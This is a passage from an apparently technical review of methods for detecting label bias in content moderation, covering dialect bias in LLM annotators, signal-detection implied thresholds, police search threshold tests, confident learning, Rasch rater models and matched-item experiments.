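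Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found larger gaps between age groups. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive people found Reddit comments. With ten labelled examples, the model's estimates were off by 8 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34 and 25 points for people aged 50 and over. Telling the model to answer as a person of a particular age, gender and education increased the error for the older group to 28 points.

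The researchers also ran a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, on three other datasets, using 1,000 individual human judgements from each. In one dataset, people had rated how sarcastic replies were. With ten examples in its prompt, the model disagreed with 38 per cent of Black raters' judgements, compared with 28 per cent for white raters, 30 per cent for Asian raters and 23 per cent for raters of mixed ethnicity.

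These figures are weak evidence of a racial disparity. Only 117 of the judgements came from Black raters, so the 38 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The researchers found no reliable differences between groups in the other two datasets, which concerned irony and hate speech about Brexit. Across all three, they ran 21 tests for differences in the model's error rate, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The sarcasm gap was the largest they found, and the largest of many gaps is often due to chance.

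All of these figures also measure disagreement with groups of *raters*. A model could predict Black raters' views of sarcasm well and still mislabel posts in AAE, or the reverse.

### Errors that many models share

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested the labelling of dialect more directly. He asked 19 AI models from nine organisations yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both standard English and AAE with the same content.

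| Question | Change in "yes" answers for AAE (percentage points) | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

A majority vote among these models would not remove a bias that nearly all of them share. Testing the models for bias by varying names could also give false reassurance. When Törnberg kept the language the same and changed only a person's first name, all 19 models were slightly *more* likely to call people with typically Black names hireable. He suggests that developers may have corrected the kind of bias that auditors look for most often.

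The difference in professionalism is easier to defend than the difference in toxicity. Many people would call an informal message less professional in any dialect, but the dialect alone should not make it toxic. The toxicity result comes from only 20 pairs of messages, and Törnberg wrote the AAE versions by applying a list of the dialect's features, so they may not represent how people actually write.

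One possible cause is that models favour text they can predict easily. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that AI judges do this, and that they give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Elle found that nine language models all predicted AAE less well than standard English. On average, they gave each successive piece of text a probability about 1.75 times lower when it was in AAE.

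Comparing texts side by side, as preference raters do, may make the problem worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 AAE tweets, each with a matching standard English version written by people. Three AI models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the AAE versions less favourably even when given one tweet at a time, and the gap generally grew when they were given both versions together. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by about half on average. Some other versions of Llama did not show the same increase, so the effect may depend on the model.

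In the side-by-side comparison, naming the dialects widened the gap further for two of the three models. By contrast, human raters in the experiment by Sap and colleagues became more lenient when they learned that a tweet was probably in AAE, so a company that gives its AI raters the same hint could get the opposite result. Kondapally and colleagues retrained one model to give both versions the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for only about half of the traits, and was less reliable when the model compared the tweets directly.

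These experiments show that AI raters can be biased against AAE, but not whether replacing human raters with them would make labels more or less fair. None of the experiments had ordinary human raters and AI models label the same AAE texts and then compared both sets of labels with those of fluent speakers. A company planning to replace its human raters could first run that comparison on its own posts, using its own labelling policy.

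## Measuring raters against expert labels

A company can look for label bias by having experts relabel a sample of posts and counting how often raters disagree with them. This gives a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each subgroup. These rates can differ between subgroups even when raters hold the groups to the same standard, and they can match even when raters don't.

### Why raw error rates can mislead

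Posts that are easy to label, such as birthday greetings, can lower a group's false positive rate without reducing the number of errors. If raters wrongly flag 45 of a group's 900 harmless posts, the rate is 5 per cent. If the group then posts 900 greetings and raters flag none of them, the rate falls to 2.5 per cent.

Bakalar and colleagues warn that harassers could exploit a company's promise to miss the same share of every group's violations. They could flood the platform with blatant insults that are easy to catch, which would lower their group's false negative rate. The company would then have to leave up more of the group's other abuse to make the rates equal again.

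Raters can also have equal error rates for two groups while holding them to different standards, if one group breaks the rule more often than the other. Bakalar and colleagues define a standard as the *implied threshold*, which is how likely an item must be to be truly positive before a decision-maker labels it positive.

Their example is a doctor deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. If leaving a cancer untreated is four times as bad as giving unnecessary chemotherapy, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having cancer is above 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent the two risks balance, because four times 20 equals 80. In general, if a false negative is $c$ times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is

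$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The formula can also be used to infer how raters weigh the two kinds of error from the threshold at which they flag posts. Raters who start flagging at a 20 per cent chance of a violation are acting as if a missed violation were four times as bad as a wrongful removal, so their *implied cost ratio* is four to one. If a company believes that errors are equally bad whichever group they affect, its raters should have the same implied threshold for every group.

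### Inferring the threshold from error rates

Nobody can observe how suspicious a post looked to a rater, so Bakalar and colleagues infer the threshold with *signal detection theory*. This model of decision-making dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have applied it to radar, medical diagnosis and policing.

In this model, each post gives the rater a signal, which is the amount of evidence that the post breaks the rule. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from violating posts follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean, $d'$ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The distance $d'$ between the curves is the *separation*, which measures how well a rater can tell violating posts from harmless ones. The rater labels a post "violating" when its signal exceeds a threshold $t$.

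The false positive rate is then the share of the harmless curve above $t$, and the false negative rate is the share of the violating curve below it:

$$\text{FPR} = 1-\Phi(t) \qquad \text{FNR} = \Phi(t-d')$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) \qquad d' = t-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

The threshold $t$ is an amount of evidence, not a probability. Converting it into a probability also requires the prevalence, $\pi$, which comes from the expert labels. By Bayes' rule, the implied cost ratio is

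$$c = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,e^{-td'+d'^2/2}$$

and the implied threshold is again $1/(1+c)$.

In an invented subgroup A, 10 per cent of posts break the rule, and raters have a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent. The curve for harmless posts is a standard bell curve, which has 5 per cent of its area above 1.64, so the threshold $t$ is 1.64. The curve for violating posts has 20 per cent of its area below the threshold, so its centre is 0.84 above $t$, and the distance between the two centres, $d'$, is about 2.49. At the threshold, the height of the violating curve is 0.280 and that of the harmless curve is 0.103. Since A has nine harmless posts for every violating one, the probability that a post at the threshold breaks the rule is $0.280/(0.280+9\times0.103)$, or 23 per cent.

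The table compares A with two other invented subgroups that have the same prevalence.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 12% | 35% |
| Separation, $d'$ | 2.49 | 2.46 | 1.67 |
| **Implied threshold** | **23%** | **11%** | **19%** |
| Implied cost ratio, $c$ | 3.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |

Raters distinguish violations from harmless posts almost equally well for A and B, but they are much stricter with B. They flag B's posts once the chance of a violation reaches 11 per cent, as if missing a violation were nearly eight times as bad as wrongly removing a post.

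B and C have the same false positive rate for different reasons. Raters are only slightly stricter with C than with A, but much worse at judging C's posts. If they applied A's implied threshold to C, they would still wrongly flag 7.6 per cent of its harmless posts and miss 41 per cent of its violations. Telling raters to be less strict might fix the problem for B, but for C they would probably need to learn more about the group's language or see more context.

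### What the method has found

Facebook's internal tool Fairness Flow compares raters' labels with expert ones to separate how hard a group's posts are to label from how strict raters are with them. Product teams could choose whether to use it. Bakalar and colleagues used hypothetical examples and published no results from Facebook's audits, and Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) contains no audit figures either. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, complained that the announcement contained "very little information" about what the tool does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Facebook's raters were stricter with some groups than with others, or whether the company corrected any differences it found.

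The method works on published error rates, such as those of the three dermatologists whose labels Daneshjou and colleagues compared with biopsies. With a prevalence of about 23 per cent for both light and dark skin, the formulas give a separation of about 1.2 on light skin and 0.6 on dark skin, and implied thresholds of about 16 and 29 per cent. The thresholds measure the dermatologists' reluctance to call lesions on dark skin malignant. They labelled lesions as if a missed cancer were about five times as bad as a false alarm on light skin, but only two and a half times as bad on dark skin.

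This is a rough calculation from very few cancers. Uncommon kinds made up a larger share of the cancers on dark skin, which probably lowered the separation and may also have distorted the implied threshold.

### When one group breaks the rule more often

Suppose that 20 per cent of A's posts broke the rule instead of 10 per cent, and that raters' error rates stayed the same. The implied threshold would rise from 23 to 40 per cent, and the cost ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.5. Raters would leave up posts with a 35 per cent chance of breaking the rule, which they would have removed under the old threshold. By this measure, if raters have the same error rates for two groups, they are more lenient towards the group with more violations.

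Raters can also apply the same standard to both groups and still have different error rates for each. At 20 per cent prevalence, B's error rates would imply a threshold of 22 per cent, almost the same as A's threshold at 10 per cent prevalence. An auditor who compared only the error rates would see twice as many false positives per harmless post in B and might wrongly conclude that raters were stricter with B.

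However, if prevalence differs between groups, a rater who doesn't know which group an author belongs to, and demands the same evidence from everyone, would fail a test that requires equal implied thresholds. Suppose two groups' posts are equally easy to judge, but violations make up 10 per cent of posts in the first group, as in A, and 20 per cent in the second. To give both groups an implied threshold of 23 per cent, raters would have to flag posts from the second group on weaker evidence, lowering $t$ from 1.64 to 1.32.

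Whether raters *should* take a group's record into account is a value judgement, and many people would say that they should not. A company that agrees can leave prevalence out of the calculation. It can compare how many times likelier a signal at the threshold is to come from a violating post than from a harmless one:

$$e^{td'-d'^2/2}$$

This ratio is 2.7 for A at any prevalence, 1.1 for B and 2.1 for C, so raters flag B's posts on very weak evidence.

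Signal detection researchers have another measure of strictness that does not depend on prevalence. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, measures how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two curves. (The paper calls this distance $c$, but it is not the cost ratio.) The distance is 0.40 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.45 for C. Raters are strictest with B by both measures, but the measures give different answers on whether raters are stricter with C than with A. When separation differs between groups, a small difference in strictness may depend on which measure the auditor picks.

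### The case for equal error rates

Equal error rates still have strong intuitive appeal. As *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out, something seems wrong if courts convict innocent Black defendants more often than innocent white ones. Authors whose harmless posts are repeatedly removed might reasonably feel the same, whatever the implied threshold.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro made the best-known argument for equal error rates and introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity, the two constraints that Blum and Stangl later studied. They argue that someone has to lose out when a decision-maker knows too little about a group, and that it should be the decision-maker.

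The main example in "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" uses about 300,000 American credit scores, which predicted repayment less accurately for minority groups than for white people. With a single cut-off for everyone, black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white people in the same position. A lender that had to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group would keep 92.8 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3 per cent under the single cut-off. It could reduce that loss by paying for information that better identifies reliable borrowers, who can do little themselves about inaccurate scores.

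A company could match the implied threshold for subgroup C to the one for subgroup A and announce that its raters apply one standard, even if they still missed twice as large a share of violations in C as in A. If it had to equalise the error rates instead, it would have a reason to find raters who understood C's posts.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reply that error rates mostly reflect how risk varies within each group. (Corbett-Davies is also one of the authors of the Facebook paper.) They use data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21 per cent of black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. If judges detained everyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of violent reoffending, black defendants would have a higher false positive rate, although the standard was the same. Equalising the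 rates at the lowest cost would take a threshold of 31 per cent for black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (The paper's text has these two figures the other way round, but it also explains that white defendants would face the stricter threshold, which only this order fits.)

Judges would then detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups could be worse off, because the victims of violent crime often come from the offender's own community. Bakalar and colleagues make a similar point with their cancer example. The best treatment policy misses 43 per cent of men's cancers and 22 per cent of women's, and any change that made these rates equal would harm at least one sex without helping the other.

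Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim about incentives. Their model predicted violence about equally well for both races, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white ones, so poor information does not explain the gap in false positives. They could close the gap by discarding information about black defendants until the AUC for that group fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. A rule requiring equal error rates could therefore reward a decision-maker for using less information.

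The reply is convincing when raters judge both groups' posts equally well but one group breaks the rule more often. Hardt and colleagues' argument is stronger when raters understand one group's posts less well, because comparing implied thresholds alone would miss this. A company that also compares separation can detect both this problem and a difference in thresholds. Hardt and colleagues present their test as a way to find possible unfairness that needs investigation, and they do not regard passing it as proof of fairness.

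*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* likewise treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a warning sign. Per 1,000 posts, A has 45 false positives and 20 false negatives, a ratio of about 2.3. B has 90 and 12, or about 7.5, and C has 90 and 35, or about 2.6. This ratio ranks the three groups in the same order as the implied cost ratio, does not require assuming bell curves, and does not change when a group posts more birthday greetings. But it can vary even under a single standard. For a group that is as easy to judge as A but has twice the prevalence, an implied threshold of 23 per cent produces a ratio of 3.1. A large gap like the one between A and B is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a small one may not reflect a difference in standards.

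### Where the method can go wrong

Signal detection reduces the effect of easy posts but does not remove it. If A's members doubled their harmless posts by adding birthday greetings, A's false positive rate would halve, while its implied threshold would fall only from 23 to 21 per cent. With ten times as many harmless posts, the threshold would fall to 18 per cent. Separation would also rise, from 2.49 to 2.80 when the harmless posts doubled, so raters would seem more skilful even though their skill had not changed.

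The method also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If the curve for A's violating posts were one and a half times as wide as the curve for its harmless ones, the same error rates would imply a threshold of 17 per cent instead of 23. The correct width cannot be determined from a single pair of error rates. Recording raters' confidence could provide several pairs, enough to check the shape of the curves, if "fairly sure" and "certain" are treated as separate thresholds.

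Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that two bell curves cannot represent posts that fall into three clusters: obviously violating, obviously harmless and truly ambiguous. Suppose raters judge all the obvious posts correctly but cannot tell the ambiguous ones apart. Each ambiguous post has a 40 per cent chance of breaking the rule, and raters flag half of them at random, so their actual threshold is 40 per cent. If 100 of a group's 1,000 posts are ambiguous and overall prevalence is 10 per cent, the formulas give an implied threshold of 30 per cent. For a second group of 1,000 posts with 200 ambiguous ones and the same prevalence, they give 25 per cent. Both estimates are too low, and an auditor comparing the groups would report a difference in strictness that does not exist.

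Separation may be low for a group because its posts are hard for anyone to judge, because raters do not know enough about the group, or because they are not trying. Bakalar and colleagues note that a rater who is biased against a group might show it by rushing through the group's posts without favouring either label. The drift-diffusion model, an extension of signal detection theory that also accounts for how long each decision takes, could help to identify such raters.

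Carelessness can also look like strictness. Suppose raters judge 90 per cent of A's posts as before but label the other 10 per cent by coin toss. Their false positive rate rises to 9.5 per cent and their false negative rate to 23 per cent. Separation falls to 2.05, as it should, but the implied threshold also falls, from 23 to 17 per cent. A company that saw only the lower threshold might tell raters to be more lenient instead of more careful.

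The most serious weakness is that experts may share the raters' mistakes. Facebook concedes that even high-quality labels can contain biases. Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 posts break the rule, and raters catch 80 of them but also wrongly flag 90 harmless posts, 50 of which contain reclaimed slurs. With accurate expert labels, the implied threshold is 15 per cent. If the experts also mistake the 50 reclaimed slurs for attacks, it rises to 28 per cent. Raters who are stricter with this group than with A would now appear more lenient, and a company that acted on the audit would make the problem worse. An expert label for posts in a dialect is therefore useful only if the expert understands both the dialect and the policy.

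### The threshold test for police searches

Researchers who study police searches face a harder version of this measurement problem. A search reveals whether a driver was carrying drugs, weapons or other contraband, but nobody learns what unsearched drivers were carrying, so researchers cannot calculate a false negative rate from the data.

A traditional test for discrimination in police searches compares each group's *hit rate*, the share of searches that find contraband. If the hit rate is lower for black drivers, officers seem to be searching them on weaker evidence. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this test fails. White drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search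 everyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. The hit rate is therefore 75 per cent for white drivers and 50 per cent for black drivers, although officers apply the same standard to both. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*, because an average over everyone searched is a poor guide to people at the margin, whose chance of carrying contraband is close to the officers' threshold.

Simoiu and colleagues' *threshold test* estimates the standard officers apply when deciding whom to search. They assume that an officer judges each driver's probability of carrying contraband and searches the driver if that probability exceeds a threshold for that race in that police department. A search then finds contraband with the probability the officer judged. For each race in each department, the data give two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate, but the model has three unknowns: the threshold,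 the average probability and how much the probability varies between drivers.

There are too few observed numbers to estimate every unknown, so the researchers assume that race and department each have a separate effect on the average and the variation. With four races and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns for 800 observed numbers. They also assume that departments are somewhat similar, which makes the estimates more stable for departments with few stops.

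They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Hit rates for black and white drivers were nearly equal, but the inferred threshold for black drivers was less than half as high. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 per cent compared with 13), which would suggest bias against white drivers, but the inferred threshold was lower for black drivers (6 per cent compared with 9), which suggests the opposite.

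Nobody knows the officers' real thresholds, so the researchers could only check the results indirectly. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test correctly found little difference. Black and Hispanic drivers also had lower thresholds than white drivers in every year, at every time of day and in every age group they examined. But officers may have suspected some groups of carrying more serious contraband, which could justify a lower threshold, and the data did not record what they suspected.

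Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, made the test much faster by using two equally wide bell curves, a model Facebook later adopted for raters. They proved that the widths must be equal for a stronger signal always to mean a higher probability. Analysing officers' decisions to frisk people in 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York took under a minute, down from nearly two hours. The inferred thresholds were again lower for black and Hispanic people than for white people.

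As a check, Pierson and colleagues simulated officers who applied their thresholds inconsistently, and the inferred thresholds fell as the inconsistency grew. Raters who are less consistent on one group's posts may likewise seem stricter with that group than they are.

More recent work casts doubt on how well the test separates officers' standards from differences between the people they stop. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, ran it separately on daylight and after-dark stops in New York, all made at times of day around twilight. The spread of risk among people of the same race should have been similar in both groups, but the test's estimates of it differed sharply. Their version assumes that the spread is the same and that officers' thresholds are no higher after dark. In simulations, it detected more of the bias but estimated the thresholds less accurately, and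 the simulated data were designed to satisfy its assumptions.

A labelling company has two advantages over researchers who study the police. Its experts can label the posts raters left up as well as those they flagged, so it can calculate both error rates. It can also show the same posts to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with the author's name and picture and one without. Because the posts are identical, any difference in strictness beyond chance must come from what raters learned about the author.

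## Estimating label bias with few or no expert labels

The methods in the previous section need expert labels for the same posts that the raters judged. These labels are expensive, and a company may not have them for decisions that former employees made years ago. Other methods need fewer expert labels, or none, but each can detect only some kinds of error.

### Predicting how a rater would have labelled the experts' items

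Suppose a company has thousands of past decisions by one rater and a few hundred expert-labelled posts that the rater never saw. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *using machine bias to measure human bias*, train a model to imitate the rater and have it label the expert-labelled posts in the rater's place. Their method has four steps.

1. For each rater, train a model to predict the rater's decisions from the content of the items.
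2. Adjust the model's cut-off separately for each subgroup. The number of items that the model labels positive, divided by the number that the rater labelled positive, should equal the same constant $c$ for every subgroup and every rater.
3. Have the adjusted model label the items with expert labels.
4. Calculate the share of truly positive items that the model catches in each subgroup, and divide the gap between subgroups by $c$.

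The second step is needed because training can add bias that the rater did not have. For example, a model may label too few items positive in a subgroup where positive labels are rare.

If $T_g$ is the share of subgroup $g$'s truly positive items that the rater catches, and $\hat T_g$ is the share that the model catches, the estimate is

$$T_A - T_B = \frac{\hat T_A - \hat T_B}{c}$$

Dong and colleagues prove that this is exact if the model has the correct mathematical form for the rater's decisions. An earlier version, *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, guaranteed only that the method would rank raters correctly from most to least biased. Raters don't need to label any of the same items, but their items and the experts' must be random samples from the same population.

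Like Wang and colleagues' formula for the true gap between groups, the proof assumes that once the rater's decision is known, the true label gives no further information about the model's prediction. It also assumes that once the prediction is known, the true label gives no further information about the decision. Taken literally, both conditions can hold only if the model copies the rater perfectly or the rater's labels are unrelated to the truth. But the formula itself needs only a weaker condition, that within each subgroup, the items the model labels positive are truly positive as often as the items the rater labelled positive.

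Even this method fails when a rater makes random mistakes, because a model averages them out. Suppose 200 of group B's 1,000 posts break the rule, and a careless rater catches 160 of them and also flags 80 harmless posts at random. A good model learns that violating posts are far more likely to be flagged. If it must flag 240 posts, as the rater did, it will flag all 200 violations and 40 harmless posts. The method would then estimate that the rater catches every violation, when the true figure is 80 per cent. If the rater catches all of group A's violations, the method would miss a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups.

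The researchers tested the method on records from four public datasets covering income, credit defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions. They simulated both the expert labels and the decisions of ten raters. The simulated raters identified about 95 per cent of truly positive men but only 50 to 90 per cent of truly positive women, depending on the rater. In half the tests, raters ranked the women correctly but set a higher threshold for labelling them positive. In the other half, they misjudged the importance of a characteristic, such as education, when rating women.

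The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true gap, averaged over the paper's 16 combinations of dataset, prevalence and type of bias.

| Method | Error with 100 expert labels per group | Error with 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating each rater (Dong and colleagues) | 8.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Training a model on the expert labels and comparing raters with it | 13.0 points | 9.5 points |
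| Comparing the shares of each group that raters label positive | 17.4 points | 17.5 points |
| Confident learning | 22.6 points | 22.6 points |

The new method did best on average, although training a model on the expert labels sometimes did about as well. Confident learning, which the next part explains, did very badly. In the tests where raters held women to a higher standard, the true gaps averaged 23 points, and confident learning was roughly as accurate as always reporting no gap.

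The test probably understates how well the third method works. If 20 per cent of each group is truly positive and raters make equally few false positives in both, a 23-point gap in the share of positives they catch produces only a 4.6-point gap in the share they label positive. The test counts the other 18 points as error, but a company that knew the true share of positives could correct for this. In the earlier version of the paper, which compared only rankings of raters, the new method was better than the third in some settings and comparable in others.

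An error of 8 points is also large if the real gap is 10. Only truly positive items count towards $\hat T_g$, and 100 expert labels contain 20 of them when prevalence is 20 per cent. The simulated raters' mistakes about women followed from the women's records, which suits a method that learns from those records. The paper includes no test on real raters. If the raters still work for the company, it can simply ask them to label the same items as the experts.

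### Finding labels that look wrong

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no expert labels. It flags labels that conflict with the predictions of a model trained on the rest of the data.

1. Train a model on the raters' labels, and use it to predict the probability that each post will be labelled "violating". The model must not have trained on the post whose label it is predicting.
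2. Calculate the average probability among posts that raters labelled violating, and the average among posts that they labelled harmless.
3. Suspect a "harmless" label if the post's probability is at least as high as the first average. Suspect a "violating" label if it is no higher than the second.

Counting the suspect labels in each subgroup gives a rough estimate of label bias. But the method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true label, which rules out label bias. Li and colleagues relax this assumption in *decoupled* confident learning, which trains a separate model and calculates separate averages for each subgroup.

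In an invented example, groups A and B each have 200 violating posts and 800 harmless ones. Raters wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless posts in both groups, but they miss 5 per cent of A's violations and 40 per cent of B's. A good model trained on these labels that can tell the groups apart will give A's violations a 0.95 probability of being flagged, B's violations 0.60 and all harmless posts 0.05.

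| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that raters missed | 10 | 80 |
| – found using one average for both groups (0.66) | 10 | 0 |
| – found using separate averages (0.79 and 0.46) | 10 | 80 |

With a single average, the method finds every missed violation in A and none in B, because 0.60 is below 0.66. A company that relied on it would correct the labels in A, the group that raters already judged well.

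Li and colleagues prove that the decoupled version finds all the wrong labels if both error rates are below 50 per cent in every subgroup and the model's probabilities match the raters' error rates, as in this example. They also allow for limited inaccuracy in the probabilities, but the proof still requires that errors within a subgroup depend only on the true label.

That condition fails for reclaimed slurs. Suppose a group has 200 violating posts, 100 harmless posts with a reclaimed slur and 700 other harmless posts. Raters flag 95 per cent of the violating posts, 90 per cent of the posts with reclaimed slurs and 2 per cent of the rest. The model gives posts with reclaimed slurs a 0.90 probability of violating, which is above the 0.89 average for posts labelled violating, so the method accepts the 90 wrong labels and reports the 10 correct ones as errors. If the company changed those 10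 labels to violating, it would remove the only evidence in its data that such posts can be harmless.

The researchers first tested the decoupled version on 10,000 artificial items, 30 per cent of which came from a smaller group. In one setting, raters missed 30 per cent of the smaller group's positives and labelled 10 per cent of the larger group's negatives as positive. The other error rates were 5 per cent.

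| Share of wrong labels found | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled confident learning | 70% | 73% |
| Ordinary confident learning | 27% | 67% |
| Random selection | 8% | 8% |

The decoupled version was also better when the larger group's error rate was 20 per cent, finding 69 per cent of the smaller group's wrong labels compared with 34 per cent. (The paper reports a third setting, but the share of wrong labels there does not fit the stated error rates.)

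These data suited separate models because the researchers made the two groups so different that the best line dividing positive from negative items in one was nearly at right angles to the best line in the other. A single model could not fit both groups well, and mostly fit the larger one. Separate models would probably help less if the same features indicate a violation in both groups. A small group might also have too few posts to train its own model.

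### Separating strict raters from bad posts

A post's label can also depend on which rater reviews it. If a company's strictest raters review most of one group's posts, they will label too many of those posts as violating, even if every rater treats all groups alike.

*Many-facet Rasch models* can separate a rater's strictness from the content of the items. Researchers often use them for exams and other assessments in which some examiners mark more harshly than others. For a yes-or-no label, one version is

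$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i + s_j + b_{jg}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$ labels post $i$ violating. $\theta_i$ measures how bad the post looks to raters in general, and $s_j$ is the rater's *severity*, or overall strictness. $b_{jg}$ is any extra strictness that the rater shows towards posts from subgroup $g$. If an average rater flags a post half the time, a rater with a severity of 1 flags it 73 per cent of the time. If that rater also has a $b_{jg}$ of 1 for the post's subgroup, the figure is 88 per cent.

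Software fits the model to the labels, using each label's rater and each item's subgroup. It estimates each rater's severity, a score for each item adjusted for who rated it, and which raters are unusually strict with which groups. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a model of this kind to separate the quality of outputs from raters' severity in OpenAI's data on text summaries. It also discusses *centrality*, a tendency to give ratings near the middle of the scale.

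The model can compare two raters only if they have judged some of the same items, or if they are connected through other raters whose items overlap with theirs. If one team at a company reviews only Arabic posts and another only Hebrew, the model could not determine whether the Arabic raters are stricter or more Arabic posts break the rules. The company would need some bilingual raters to review posts in both languages.

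In 2025, researchers applied a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 ratings of chatbot safety from DICES, a public dataset. They reported a detection rate of 39.1 per cent for one group of raters and 28.7 per cent for another. The first group may have noticed more real problems or simply been stricter, so the gap does not establish which raters were right. Both rates describe groups of raters, so the gap is not evidence that raters mislabel content about one group more often than content about another. To look for label bias, the researchers would have to add a term for the group that each conversation concerns, like $b_{jg}$ above.

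Even then, the model could not detect a bias that all raters share. If every rater became stricter with group B, so that $b_{jB}$ rose by 1 for all of them, lowering $\theta_i$ by 1 for all of B's posts would leave every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the labels whether B's posts really are worse or every rater judges them too harshly. In practice, they fix the average of the $b$ terms at zero, so they can only compare raters with one another.

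This weakness also affects Li and colleagues' test of decoupled confident learning on real posts. They used a 2020 hate speech dataset whose creators had asked raters about eight aspects of each post, such as whether it incited violence. The creators then removed inconsistent raters and combined the remaining answers using a Rasch model. Li and colleagues treated the results as correct and found that the decoupled version detected more wrong labels than other methods for every group. But if raters had misunderstood a group's language, their answers about the eight aspects could contain the same misunderstanding.

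### What agreement between raters can hide

Many companies check labels by measuring how often raters agree, for example with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The formula does not contain the true label. The table shows two raters' answers for 1,000 posts from each of two invented groups. The pattern of answers is the same for both groups, but in group B both raters mistake 100 reclaimed slurs for attacks.

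| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that both raters flag | 180 | 180 |
| – of which harmless | 0 | 100 |
| Posts that only one rater flags | 40 | 40 |
| Posts that neither rater flags (all harmless) | 780 | 780 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.88** | **0.88** |
| **Each rater's false positive rate** | **1.3%** | **12.2%** |

(Half of the disputed posts break the rule, and each rater is right about half of them.)

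Any statistic based only on these answers will be the same for both groups. Because raters may share stereotypes, Dong and colleagues do not treat the majority's answer as the truth.

Kappa can also differ between groups whose labels are equally good. If two raters agree on 96 per cent of posts but each flags only 5 per cent, kappa is 0.58. A group with few violations may therefore appear to have worse labels than a group with many.

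### Changing only who the item seems to be about

Showing raters the same posts with and without the author's name is one example of a test with *matched items*, which can reveal some biases that all raters share, even without expert labels. In general, a researcher makes two copies of an item that differ only in a cue to someone's identity, and randomly decides which copy each rater sees. The effect of the cue is a single difference:

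$$\Delta = P(\text{violating} \mid \text{first cue}) - P(\text{violating} \mid \text{second cue})$$

No rater should see both copies, because a rater who saw both might guess the test's purpose. The result therefore describes the workforce as a whole, unless each rater judges many items.

Detecting small differences takes many decisions. If raters flag 10 per cent of posts with the first cue and 15 per cent with the second, a standard test needs about 700 independent decisions on each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. If the second figure is 12 per cent, it needs about 3,800. Using borderline posts reduces the number needed, because small changes in strictness mostly affect those posts, but the gap will probably be larger on them than on ordinary posts.

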